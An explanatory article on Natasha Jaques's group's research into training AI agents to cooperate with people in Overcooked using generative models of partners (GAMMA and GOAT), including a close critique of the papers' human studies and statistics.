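# Natasha Jaques's research on training AI to cooperate with people using generative models of human partners

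## Why agents trained with copies of themselves fail with people

Natasha Jaques's research group at the University of Washington trains AI agents to cooperate with people they have never met. The agents first practise in simulation with a wide range of artificial partners. These partners come from a generative model, a neural network that learns from recorded play and then produces new players. In the cooking game Overcooked, people mostly scored higher with these agents than with agents trained by earlier methods.

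Jaques is an assistant professor of computer science and engineering at the university and a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. Her group, the Social Reinforcement Learning lab, started in January 2024. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The Overcooked work appears in two papers. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), by Yancheng Liang, Daphne Chen, Abhishek Gupta, Simon Du and Jaques, introduced the generative partners under the name GAMMA. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), by Paresh Chaudhary, Liang, Chen, Du and Jaques, introduced GOAT, which adds an adversary that picks the practice partners.

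The practical aims in the two papers include household robots, self-driving cars and machines that help elderly or disabled people at home. Jaques's own reasons are broader. In an invited talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *Social Reinforcement Learning for Coordination, Social Reasoning, and Online Adaptation* (2024), she asked why AI agents in the physical world are "still so dumb" if artificial general intelligence is just around the corner. They struggle to coordinate with others and to deal with situations their training didn't cover, while humans and animals can handle both. She credits social learning for the difference, and thinks more social intelligence would make AI agents more adaptable generally.

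Jaques also connects her research to safety through a project on language models. She holds a 2025 fellowship from the AI2050 programme, and Schmidt Sciences' page *Natasha Jaques* lists the project under alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. She wants to train models that adapt to each other, as a simulation of how people might adapt to AI, and use them to build systems that respond safely, suit each user and change the user's behaviour as little as possible. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about AI in general in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a position paper at the conference ICML. Developers usually train a system as though the world were a fixed source of feedback, but once the system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems respond to it, changing the conditions it was trained for.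 They conclude that even an extremely capable system built on that assumption is unlikely to cooperate, and that agents that coordinate with people need designs that capture the diversity of human behaviour and allow steering at deployment.

### The kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test that most of this research uses, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. At each timestep, a player can move one square in any of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it, for example to pick up an onion or put one down on a counter. To make a soup, the pair must put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 timesteps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns 20 points, and both players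 receive the same reward.

This work isn't hard for one cook, but two cooks have to share it and keep out of each other's way. How hard that is depends on the layout of the kitchen. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts. The most important one here is Counter Circuit, where the cooks move around a ring with a long counter in the middle. They can carry onions around the ring in either direction, or one cook can put onions on the counter for the other to pick up from the far side and drop into a pot. Passing onions this way saves a lot of walking, but only if the partner picks them up.

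Liang and colleagues added a harder kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, which has the same layout as Counter Circuit but adds tomatoes, so the cooks can make either onion soup or tomato soup. Each player now has to work out which soup the other is making. In the original kitchens a misunderstanding usually only wastes time, but here a cook who drops a tomato into the other's onion soup can ruin the dish and leave the game in a state that Liang and colleagues describe as unrecoverable.

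### What goes wrong with self-play

The usual way to train a game-playing agent without human data is self-play, in which the agent plays against or alongside a copy of itself and both improve. Self-play has produced superhuman players of Go, chess and poker. Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to explain why it is risky when the players are on the same side. In the competitive game, the agent plans for a strong opponent, so a human mistake helps it, and it gets 7 points where it expected 3. In the cooperative game, the agent expects its partner to play the best joint plan and aims for an outcome worth 8. The human takes the wrong branch, and the pair gets 1, the worst result on the tree.

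Agents trained with copies of themselves can fail even with partners who make no mistakes. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pick one of ten levers without talking, and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, an agent settles by chance on one of the nine and scores 1 every time with its copy. When it plays with an agent that someone else trained in the same way, the two match about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. The tenth lever is the sensible choice with a stranger because it is the only one that stands out, but self-play never picks it because the others are worth more.

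An agent's self-play score is the score it gets with its copy, and its cross-play score is the score it gets with a different agent. The lever game shows how far apart the two can be. The agent has learned a convention, which *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) defines as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, such as driving on the left. Conventions are useful to everyone who shares them, and an agent's copy always shares its conventions.

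Carroll and colleagues saw the same thing in a kitchen with two pots. Their self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, which works well when both partners are copies. People use both pots, so the agent would wait for the human to deliver a soup from the top pot while the human had gone to fill the bottom one.

Hu and colleagues use the term zero-shot coordination for playing well with a new partner without practising together first. In their work, the new partners were other AI agents that were also designed to play with unfamiliar partners. The Overcooked researchers apply the term to playing with people, whose habits are not designed.

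### Copying people, or practising with a crowd

One remedy is to train the agent with a model of a person. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen. They then used behaviour cloning, training a network to predict from the state of the kitchen which of six actions the human would take. The clones were crude and sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers had to add a rule that made a stuck clone act at random. They then used reinforcement learning to train a new agent, the Cooperator, to score as many points as possible with the clone. The method is called PPO-BC, after the learning algorithm, PPO, and behaviour cloning. The researchers used only half of the recordings to train this clone. They trained a second clone, the human proxy, on the other half and used it in place of a person in automatic tests.

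They then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent for all five kitchen layouts. On three layouts, PPO-BC scored higher than the agents trained only with other AI agents, and on the other two it roughly matched the best of them. Its advantage across all layouts was statistically significant but smaller than with the human proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by learning the self-play agents' odd habits and working around them. PPO-BC did less well on Counter Circuit, where the clone imitated human players very poorly.

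They concluded that training should take account of real human behaviour, but they also raised another possible explanation for their results. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so PPO-BC may simply have learned to cope with more varied situations, regardless of whether the variety came from people. They thought this unlikely but did not rule it out.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, in effect relied on that possibility. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), trains the Cooperator with a population of partners and uses no recordings of people. They trained 32 agents in self-play, identical except for their random starting points, so that different agents would arrive at different conventions. They saved three snapshots of each agent, one from before training, one from when it earned half its final reward, and one from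 the end of training. The early snapshots stand in for unskilled partners. The Cooperator then learned to do as well as it could with all 96 snapshots, which were no longer learning, so only the Cooperator could adapt.

When the Cooperator trained only with finished agents, without the snapshots, its average with a human proxy fell from 10.6 soups per game to 4.7. Training with experts who follow different conventions evidently doesn't prepare an agent well for a partner of average skill.

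Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with a mixture of agents. Teams with FCP delivered more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a human clone, as PPO-BC is, and people preferred FCP as a partner. FCP also largely avoided the habit of favouring one pot. On a scale from 0 (uses both pots equally) to 1 (uses only one), it scored 0.11, close to the human score of 0.14, while the other agents still strongly favoured a single pot.

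Later methods tried to make the population more varied. In *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (MEP), Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) reward the partners for being unpredictable as a group and train the Cooperator more often with those it finds hardest to work with. In CoMeDi, Sarkar and colleagues add partners that score badly with the existing ones, and start some practice games from mixed situations so that a partner cannot tell when sabotaging the game would be rewarded.

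The two human studies made partly different comparisons, so they seem to disagree less than their titles suggest about whether human data are necessary. Both found that practising with a human clone beats plain self-play, but only Strouse and colleagues also compared the clone approach with FCP. They recorded just five human games per layout and used half of that material for the practice partner, well under what Carroll and colleagues had. Their result is good evidence that a varied population beats a single clone made from very little data, but weaker evidence about what more recordings, or a better use of them, could do. When Liang and colleagues later tested the earlier methods with people on Multi-strategy Counter, PPO-BC did better than all the populations.

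### What both remedies leave out

Reinforcement learning needs far more play than recordings of people provide. The 2019 data contain about 18,000 timesteps per layout, while Liang and colleagues train each Cooperator for at least 100 million. For Multi-strategy Counter, they had to collect their own recordings and got 38 short games. A single clone also has to represent everyone in the data, and Liang and colleagues found that its play covers only part of the range of styles in the recordings.

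Simulated partners require only computing time, but each one has to be trained and plays in only one way. Strouse and colleagues acknowledged that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population. Even on Multi-strategy Counter, a fairly simple layout, the CoMeDi population had no strategies that used tomatoes. A Cooperator trained with that population had no experience with half the dishes, though a human partner could easily choose to make tomato soup.

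Liang and colleagues wanted to keep the large amount of data that simulation provides while getting closer to the variety of real people. They proposed training one generative model on recorded games from humans, simulated agents or both, and drawing a new partner from it for every practice game. These partners can combine styles in ways that appear in none of the recordings.

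## How the simulated partners are made and chosen

GAMMA starts from a population such as those of FCP, MEP or CoMeDi. Liang and colleagues record 100,000 games that the members play with each other, then train a partner model on the recordings instead of pairing the Cooperator with the members directly.

### The partner model

The partner model is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder takes a whole recorded game and compresses it into the latent vector z, a list of 16 numbers. The decoder takes z and everything that has happened in the game so far, and predicts the player's next action. Because the decoder doesn't receive the rest of the game, z is its only source of information about any part of the player's style that hasn't shown yet. The 16 numbers come to represent whatever helps the decoder predict, without anyone labeling the styles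 or assigning meanings to the numbers.

For each recorded game τ, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, τ₀…ₜ₋₁) − β · KL( q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I) )

The first term measures how much probability the decoder p gives to the actions aₜ that the player took. In the second term, q(z | τ) is the encoder's output, a range of plausible values for each of the 16 numbers, described by a mean and a standard deviation. N(0, I) is the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each number. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's output is from that bell curve. For a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This equals 0 when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and rises to 4.5 if the mean moves to 3.

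This penalty lets the model generate new partners. Without it, the encoder could place the games far apart in the latent space, and a randomly drawn z would land in the gaps, where the decoder has had no training. The penalty keeps the games close together around zero, so a random draw usually lands near some of them, and a z between two games tends to decode into a mixture of both styles.

The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. If it is too high, every game gets the same range of z, which then carries no information about style. Chaudhary and colleagues, who use the same kind of model for GOAT, raise β gradually from 0 to 1 and save versions of the model during training. Their formula is printed correctly, but Liang and colleagues' paper has a plus sign before the penalty, which would reward the encoder for scattering the games' z values. This is almost certainly a misprint, since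 drawing partners from a standard normal would then make no sense.

To train the Cooperator, GAMMA draws a new z from the standard normal for every episode, and the decoder uses that z to play the partner until the episode ends. Reinforcement learning adjusts the Cooperator to raise the two players' shared score. The Cooperator is not given z, so it has to use its memory of the game so far to infer from its partner's behaviour what kind of partner it has.

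At 400 timesteps per game, GAMMA's 100 million timesteps of training amount to 250,000 games, each with a newly drawn partner. FCP's Cooperator had 96 partners in all. Many of GAMMA's partners will be nearly identical, though, and their range of styles still depends on the recordings.

### Using a handful of human games

The partner model can learn from human games as well as simulated ones, but there are only about 16 human games for Counter Circuit and 38 for Multi-strategy Counter. The appendices of Liang and colleagues' paper give differing counts, but the difference hardly matters when there are 100,000 simulated games.

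Fine-tuning the whole partner model on the human games means continuing its training with that data. Liang and colleagues found that this made the model overfit. With so few examples, the encoder and decoder can memorise the games, and the model loses the variety it learned from the simulated players. Chaudhary and colleagues identify the same risk as the main limitation of GOAT, which also needs enough data for its partner model to learn a distribution rather than a few examples.

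Human-adaptive sampling, the method behind GAMMA HA, needs less human data. Liang and colleagues run the human games through the encoder to find where they lie in the latent space, then draw the Cooperator's practice partners from around the mean of those positions instead of around zero. They also fine-tune the decoder on the human games so that it imitates people better in that region. A few dozen games may be enough to estimate the centre of the region, though they are far too few to teach a network how to cook.

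The mean is a crude summary, however. If half the people in a kitchen passed onions over the counter and half carried them around it, the mean could fall on a style that nobody uses. This would matter less if the draws spread widely enough to include both styles.

### Paying an adversary to find hard partners

GAMMA draws partners at random, regardless of how the Cooperator is doing, so late in training the Cooperator may spend much of its practice with partners it already handles well. GOAT replaces the random draw with an adversary, a small network that chooses z once per game and does not play the game itself. Choosing a reward for the adversary is difficult.

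When an agent has a task to itself, adversarial training often rewards an adversary for lowering the agent's score. In a cooperative game, a partner rewarded this way could most surely lower the team's score by refusing to cooperate. If it were free to learn anything, it could block the passage to the serving counter or spoil the soup. The Cooperator would learn little from such a partner, because nothing the Cooperator did would help, and people who want to make soup don't behave like this.

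Some earlier methods also required each partner to score well with a copy of itself. Chaudhary and colleagues explain how partners can get around this requirement with a "handshake". For instance, a partner might begin every game by turning on the spot. Its copy does the same, and the two cook normally. If the other player doesn't turn, the partner sabotages the rest of the game.

GOAT guards against sabotage mainly by freezing the decoder. The adversary can change z but not the decoder's weights, so it can only select behaviours that the partner model can already produce. The model was trained on games in which both players were trying to score, so it should not have learned to sabotage. Chaudhary and colleagues checked this in a small matrix game, where one player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and they share the payoff in that cell. They trained a partner model with two latent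 numbers on four cooperative policies. As they moved z across the latent space, the decoder produced only the cooperative choices it had learned.

That is reassuring, but the setting is very different from a kitchen. A frozen network can still behave oddly when z is far from the values used in training. Chaudhary and colleagues evidently allow for this, because they penalise the adversary for drifting from the standard normal and put hard limits on its output. Their listed settings include a "mean scaling" of 60. If that is how far the adversary can move the mean of z, the limit is very loose, since values drawn from a standard normal rarely go beyond 3 in either direction.

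Freezing the decoder also doesn't make every partner useful. Some of the players it imitates are bad at the game, and an adversary rewarded for low scores will keep choosing them.

### Regret

GOAT's way of avoiding useless partners comes from Jaques's earlier work on mazes. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, a method in which an adversary builds mazes for an agent to practise in. When the adversary was rewarded for the agent's failures, it built mazes with no way through. PAIRED therefore adds a second agent, the antagonist, which tries the same mazes. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the first agent's score. This difference, called the regret, estimates how much better the first agent could have done.

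The adversary now gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. It gets the most reward for a maze that the antagonist can solve and the agent can't. Among those mazes, the easy ones bring it more reward, since the antagonist is rewarded for finishing quickly. As the agent learns to solve them, the adversary stops getting reward for these mazes and has to build harder ones, so the agent gets a curriculum without anyone designing it.

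Agents trained this way solved a hand-made labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained with an adversary that only minimised the score solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

Dennis and colleagues connect the three approaches to old rules for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown. Random mazes correspond to Laplace's principle of treating all possibilities as equally likely. The score-minimising adversary corresponds to Abraham Wald's rule of preparing for the worst, and PAIRED follows Leonard Savage's rule of minimising the largest possible regret. GAMMA's random draws of partners are roughly equivalent to random mazes, while GOAT applies Savage's rule.

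GOAT needs no separate antagonist. It lets each partner play once with its own copy and once with the Cooperator, and takes the difference:

Regret = V(partner, partner) − V(partner, Cooperator)

V is the expected score of a pair. The adversary learns to raise the regret, and the Cooperator learns to lower it. The Cooperator can't affect the first term, so it can lower the regret only by raising the team's score.

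Some invented numbers make the difference clear. Suppose the adversary can choose among three partners:

| Partner | Score with its copy | Score with the Cooperator | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: easy to work with | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| B: stands still | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| C: capable, with unfamiliar habits | 100 | 30 | 70 |

An adversary that minimises the team's score picks B, who leaves the Cooperator to cook alone, while one that maximises regret picks C. The Cooperator has something to learn from C, because it is possible to score 100 with this partner and the Cooperator can't yet.

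Maximising regret would not be enough without the frozen decoder. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) show this in *ROTATE* by training new partners from scratch to maximise regret. In each of their test game's five rounds, two players earn a point if they both choose H or both choose T. Either player can instead sabotage, which deducts a point and ends the game. Partners trained only to maximise regret from the start of the game became almost certain to sabotage in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. They could behave well in the situations they reached with their ideal partner and ruin the game in all others. Wang and colleagues prevented this by also rewarding partners for staying competent in every situation that came up in training. GOAT relies on the recorded games to prevent this sabotage.

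### A partner that regret can miss

GOAT's version of regret has its own weakness, though this is an inference from the formula and not something Chaudhary and colleagues report. A partner who only fetches onions and leaves them on the counter would score 0 with a copy of itself, like the partner who stands still, because two such players never serve a soup. A good Cooperator could do very well with this partner by filling the pots and serving the soup. But the regret can never rise above zero, however badly the Cooperator does, so the adversary has no reason to choose the onion fetcher.

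Some people do play like this. In one game described on Liang and colleagues' project page, the human player stayed below the counter and mostly put onions on it, and the GAMMA Cooperator learned during the game to take them to the pot.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the Cooperator with the best possible partner rather than with a copy. Suppose the onion fetcher scores 60 with the Cooperator and could score 120 with an ideal teammate (these numbers are also invented). Their method gives a regret of 60, while GOAT's gives −60. However, they must train an approximately ideal teammate for every new partner, whereas GOAT needs only one extra game.

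How much GOAT loses in practice is unclear. Its partner model learns from MEP agents, which train by playing with copies of themselves and so have to learn every step of making a soup. Pure specialists are therefore probably rare among the partners the decoder can produce. If so, the adversary's flaw would be harmless, but the Cooperator would also get little practice with specialists from any source.

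### What the simulations found

Liang and colleagues trained one Cooperator with the members of a population and another with a partner model trained on that population's games, then scored each Cooperator with a human proxy. Training with the partner model generally led to higher scores, and MEP was the best population to build the model from. Both Cooperators depended on the same underlying agents, so the gain presumably came from the styles that the model fills in between those agents.

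The partner model can't learn behavior that is entirely missing from its training data. For example, a model trained on the CoMeDi population's games for Multi-strategy Counter had no examples of tomato soup to learn from. Random sampling and an adversary are both limited to what the decoder has learned, no matter how many samples are drawn.

Chaudhary and colleagues first tested GOAT in a larger matrix game with several separate groups of rewarding choices, some with higher rewards than others. Plain self-play and MEP got stuck on some of the groups. CoMeDi found all of them and favoured the one with the highest reward, but chose the others about equally often, whatever their reward. GOAT also found them all, in large part because its partner model had learned from eight CoMeDi policies, but it chose the low-reward groups less often than CoMeDi did.

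They then trained Cooperators for Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter and tracked their scores when playing with a human proxy. Averaged over five training runs, GOAT improved faster than FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and GAMMA in both kitchens and ended with a higher score. But GOAT has to play a second game to measure each partner's score with its copy, so if the training curves count only the Cooperator's own games, GOAT needs more computing than they show.

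Chaudhary and colleagues also plotted the adversary's choices of z over time. The choices were spread out at first, then gathered in one region, and later moved to others. The researchers take this as a sign of a curriculum in which the Cooperator masters one kind of partner, the regret falls, and the adversary chooses a different kind. The plot fits that account, but it doesn't by itself show that the later partners were harder or that the Cooperator had mastered the earlier ones.

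The best evidence that regret helps comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. Chaudhary and colleagues kept the frozen decoder but rewarded the adversary for lowering the team's score instead of for regret. On Multi-strategy Counter, this adversary mostly chose partners from one region of the latent space, where partners earned very little. One of them stood still in a corner, much like partner B above. The Cooperator trained with this adversary did worse with the human proxy than GOAT's Cooperator did.

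### Why a human proxy is not enough

Most of these kitchen results depend on the human proxy, which gives PPO-BC an unfair advantage because the proxy closely resembles the clone that PPO-BC trains with. Carroll and colleagues trained the clone and the proxy on separate halves of the same recordings, using the same method and the same hand-picked features of the kitchen.

The clones aren't identical, and an agent that Carroll and colleagues trained directly with the proxy did better on the test than PPO-BC. But the clones predicted the people in the later study much worse than they predicted the proxy, which may also help explain why PPO-BC's lead was smaller with people.

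GOAT, FCP, MEP and CoMeDi train without human recordings, as does GAMMA when it learns only from simulated players, so comparisons among them don't have this bias. The proxy's other faults still affect these comparisons. On Counter Circuit, two clones playing together score well below an average human pair, which makes the proxy least convincing in one of the two kitchens that matter most here. The proxy also can't adapt to an unfamiliar partner during a game, as people can, or report that the partner was frustrating.

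Researchers keep using proxies because they are easy enough to run throughout training. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Jaques's group, still reports proxy scores, but it also includes a study in which 73 people played with the agents.

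## What happened when people played with the agents

Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The players played 60-second games of Overcooked with nine agents in random order and rated each partner after the game. All the games took place in Counter Circuit or Multi-strategy Counter. The researchers had trained each agent five times from different random starting points, and they picked one version at random for every game so that one lucky training run could not decide the result.

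Four of the agents came from earlier methods: FCP, CoMeDi, MEP and PPO-BC. Another four practised with a partner model trained on the simulated players or human recordings that those methods used. The ninth, GAMMA HA, used both MEP's simulated players and human recordings. Nobody in the study had contributed to those recordings.

The table gives the average team scores, with each soup worth 20 points. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two agents were equally good. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Liang and colleagues adjusted their p-values upwards because they made many comparisons.

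| Comparison | Counter Circuit | p | Multi-strategy Counter | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP → FCP + GAMMA | 26.2 → 57.9 | < 0.001 | 34.4 → 65.4 | < 0.001 |
| CoMeDi → CoMeDi + GAMMA | 56.9 → 72.2 | < 0.001 | 27.1 → 34.7 | 0.003 |
| MEP → MEP + GAMMA | 76.2 → 81.1 | 0.64 | 64.0 → 88.3 | < 0.001 |
| PPO-BC → PPO-BC + GAMMA | 53.5 → 59.7 | 0.01 | 85.3 → 77.5 | 0.07 |
| Best earlier method → GAMMA HA | 76.2 (MEP) → 91.1 | < 0.001 | 85.3 (PPO-BC) → 93.1 | 0.43 |

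The partner model helped in most cases. With FCP's simulated players, it raised the average on Counter Circuit from 1.3 soups per game to 2.9. With MEP's simulated players, it raised the score on Multi-strategy Counter by 38%, but the small gain on Counter Circuit could easily be due to chance. The CoMeDi agents stayed below two soups per game on Multi-strategy Counter even with GAMMA, because CoMeDi's simulated players never make tomato soup.

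The gain over FCP is partly due to the weak version of FCP used in the comparison. Liang and colleagues trained it with 24 partners, a quarter of the number Strouse and colleagues had used. It scored far below PPO-BC in both kitchens, whereas in the 2021 study FCP had beaten an agent trained with a human clone. But the partner model learned from the same 24 partners, so it evidently made much better use of a small population.

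The exception is PPO-BC on Multi-strategy Counter, which scored lower with GAMMA. The drop was close to significant (p = 0.07). Liang and colleagues list this p-value beside the hypothesis that GAMMA improves PPO-BC, so it is easy to misread as a nearly significant improvement.

### How big is GAMMA HA's lead?

GAMMA HA had the highest average in both kitchens. It led the best earlier method by 20% on Counter Circuit, where that was MEP, and by 9% on Multi-strategy Counter, where it was PPO-BC. Liang and colleagues report leads of 60% and 43% over the most competitive earlier methods, but these figures don't match the scores they published.

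The 60% matches GAMMA HA's lead over CoMeDi. An older table of human scores in the appendix, marked as outdated, leaves out MEP and has CoMeDi as the best earlier method on Counter Circuit, so the 60% may be left over from a draft written before MEP was added to the comparison. The 43% doesn't match any lead exactly. It is closest to the 45% lead over MEP, which scored 21 points below PPO-BC in that kitchen.

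GAMMA HA scored 9% higher than PPO-BC on Multi-strategy Counter, a difference of less than half a soup per game. Going by the reported standard errors, the p-value would be just under 0.05 without the adjustment for multiple comparisons. GAMMA HA may well be better there, but the study doesn't establish it.

GAMMA HA also trained for longer than MEP. The Cooperators that used human data, including GAMMA HA and PPO-BC, trained for 150 million timesteps, and the others trained for 100 million. Some of GAMMA HA's 20% lead over MEP on Counter Circuit could come from this longer training.

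### What the human recordings were worth

PPO-BC did surprisingly well on Multi-strategy Counter. It scored 85 with new people, while the best agent trained directly with a simulated population scored 64. On Counter Circuit the order was reversed, with PPO-BC at 54 and MEP at 76.

The amount of data can't explain this, because the two sets of recordings contain roughly the same number of timesteps. The clone for Counter Circuit may simply have been worse, as Carroll and colleagues had found. Another likely reason is that simulated partners develop their own conventions for when to use onions and when to use tomatoes, and these need not match people's. Even a crude clone is trained on recordings of which soups people tend to make, and that may matter more than variety among partners when one wrong ingredient can ruin a soup.

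Comparing GAMMA HA with MEP + GAMMA is the best way to see what human data adds to GAMMA, because both learned from the same simulated population. GAMMA HA scored 10 points more on Counter Circuit and 5 more on Multi-strategy Counter. Liang and colleagues didn't test these differences for statistical significance, but going by their standard errors, the first is probably real and the second could be chance. GAMMA HA's extra training may also have contributed to both.

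In the outdated table, GAMMA HA used FCP's players instead of MEP's, and the human recordings raised the score on Multi-strategy Counter much more, from 74 for FCP + GAMMA to 104 for GAMMA HA. This suggests that a few human games can make up for a poor simulated population but add less to a good one. Counter Circuit doesn't fit this pattern, since the recordings added only 5 points to the FCP version there.

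In the same table, a version of GAMMA HA that fine-tuned the whole partner model on the human games scored 92 on Counter Circuit but only 34 on Multi-strategy Counter, far below the agent that used no human data. Liang and colleagues blame overfitting, and later largely fixed the problem by strengthening the penalty that keeps the latent space compact.

PPO-BC + GAMMA, whose partner model learned only from human games, scored 6 points higher than an agent trained with a single clone on Counter Circuit, but 8 points lower on Multi-strategy Counter. Without simulated players, the partner model was therefore not reliably better than a single clone.

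### The GOAT study

Chaudhary and colleagues ran a smaller study in the same two kitchens, with 40 people recruited on Prolific. Each person played six rounds, with GOAT and five other agents (FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PPO-BC and MEP + GAMMA) in random order.

On Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored significantly higher than all five methods it was compared with, and 38% higher than GAMMA, which Chaudhary and colleagues consider the previous state of the art. On Counter Circuit, it beat FCP, CoMeDi and PPO-BC but did not differ significantly from MEP or MEP + GAMMA. Chaudhary and colleagues show the average scores only in a chart, so the sizes of the other differences are hard to judge.

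In the abstract of the conference version, Chaudhary and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance on Overcooked without distinguishing between kitchen layouts. They are more careful in their conference slides, where they claim better performance with real players only in harder layouts.

This study did not include GAMMA HA, though GAMMA HA had the highest scores in the first study and Liang and colleagues recommend it as the best agent to try in their online demo. GAMMA HA uses human recordings and GOAT does not, which is some reason to leave it out, but the study did include PPO-BC, which also uses them. The results therefore show that GOAT beats the version of GAMMA that samples partners at random, but not whether it beats the best version.

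GAMMA HA and GOAT can be roughly compared because both studies included MEP + GAMMA. On Multi-strategy Counter, GAMMA HA scored 5% higher than MEP + GAMMA and GOAT scored 38% higher, so GOAT is probably the better agent there. On Counter Circuit, GAMMA HA scored 12% higher than MEP + GAMMA while GOAT had no clear lead, so GAMMA HA could be better. However, different people played in the two studies, and a difference of half a soup would change these percentages a good deal.

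Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that GOAT had no clear lead on Counter Circuit because all the best agents were already close to the highest possible score. The first study is evidence against this, because GAMMA HA scored 15 points more than MEP on that layout, or three quarters of a soup per game. A score higher than MEP's was therefore possible, even if longer training helped GAMMA HA reach it.

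A simpler explanation, though only a guess, is that the MEP population may already cover most of what people do in the simpler kitchen. GOAT's more sophisticated search would then find little new there, whereas GAMMA HA added information about people.

Chaudhary and colleagues also call GOAT "statistically equivalent" to MEP and MEP + GAMMA on Counter Circuit, which is too strong. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two agents are equally good, especially with so few players. Their p-value for MEP is exactly 1.0, which suggests that they adjusted the p-values for the ten comparisons and then lowered the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.005. Adjusting twice makes a real difference harder to detect, although the conclusions here are the same either way.

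### What the players thought of their partners

A team's score doesn't show how the work was shared, because a good player can make up for a useless agent by doing most of the cooking. Liang and colleagues therefore asked the players to rate each agent's ability to coordinate with them on a five-point scale from "very poor" to "very good". They also asked whether the agent adapted to them, whether it behaved like a human and whether it was frustrating.

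Agents that scored higher mostly got better ratings. Players rated FCP + GAMMA and GAMMA HA as better at adapting than the corresponding earlier agents in both kitchens, and found these two the least frustrating. But on Multi-strategy Counter, they rated PPO-BC + GAMMA above PPO-BC, although PPO-BC scored higher. They also rated CoMeDi highly on Counter Circuit, although it served fewer soups there than CoMeDi + GAMMA.

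One player's complaint about PPO-BC may help explain the first case. The player said the agent did everything itself, ignored the onions they had put on the counter, and kept getting in the way. An agent like that can serve plenty of soup while cooperating poorly. This would be a serious fault in a household robot, and the score alone wouldn't show it.

Players who liked an agent often mentioned that it adjusted to them. One noticed that FCP + GAMMA began putting onions on the counter after the player started doing it. Another liked that when the agent was blocking the path, "it moved out of the way". Players also described the GAMMA agents as logical and deliberate. They complained that the earlier agents made random moves, carried onions around for no reason or skipped recipe steps.

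Liang and colleagues suspect that the agents became erratic when people did things that had never come up in training. Videos of games on their project page show three earlier agents that had each learned one way to share the work and could not switch to another. One kept carrying onions around the left side of the kitchen while the human tried to pass them over the counter, and the two could end up blocking each other. Another stopped working when an onion appeared on the central counter. The third waited for the human to pass it an onion, even if the human did nothing.

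These examples help explain the failures, but the researchers picked them and don't report how many players made each kind of comment. The ratings may also come partly from an earlier round of testing. When Liang and colleagues discuss the ratings, they never mention the MEP agents, and they call GAMMA HA by a name that otherwise belongs to the outdated table. That table has eight agents, and at one point they refer to eight rounds of play instead of nine.

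Chaudhary and colleagues had players rate the six agents on similar questions, and GOAT's ratings for adaptation, human-likeness and frustration were mixed. Its 38% lead on Multi-strategy Counter is therefore good evidence that teams with GOAT served more soup, but weaker evidence that people found it a better partner.

### Who played, and how many games

Both studies tested the agents with people the agents had never played with, which is the right way to test zero-shot coordination. The random order of the agents matters because people improved with practice. Liang and colleagues found that team scores rose with the number of rounds played, so a fixed order would have unfairly favored the last agents.

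Random order doesn't remove every effect of this learning. By the fifth or sixth round, a player has practised with several agents and may have picked up habits from them, such as passing onions over the counter. First-round scores would better show how an agent does with someone who hasn't played with one before, but neither paper reports them.

The games also lasted only a minute. That was enough to make four or five soups with a good partner, but it gave the players little time to notice each other's habits and respond. A longer game might favour an agent that adapts well, or it might give people time to learn to work around a bad one.

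In the GAMMA study, 83% of the players were between 18 and 37, and only 6% were 49 or older. About half called themselves novices at Overcooked, and 18% were novices at video games in general. The players' range of skill is useful, but their ages are a poor match for one of the uses Liang and colleagues have in mind, robots that help elderly people at home.

The most serious problem is that neither paper gives the number of games behind each average. If 80 people played nine games each, the GAMMA study had 720 games, or 40 for each agent in each kitchen. The reported precision is too high for 40 games. On Counter Circuit, FCP averaged 26.24 points with a standard error (a measure of how far chance is likely to have moved the average) of 0.96. Each soup is worth 20 points, so every score is a multiple of 20. Scores with this average vary least if every game ends with one or two soups, and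 even then 80 games, twice that many, would give a standard error of about 1.04. A standard error of 0.96 would take at least 94 games, and in practice many more, since some teams must have served no soup or three.

The number of players is also uncertain. Liang and colleagues report that 17.9% were video game novices and 49.5% were Overcooked novices, but neither percentage is possible with 80 players. The smallest group that fits both percentages is 95.

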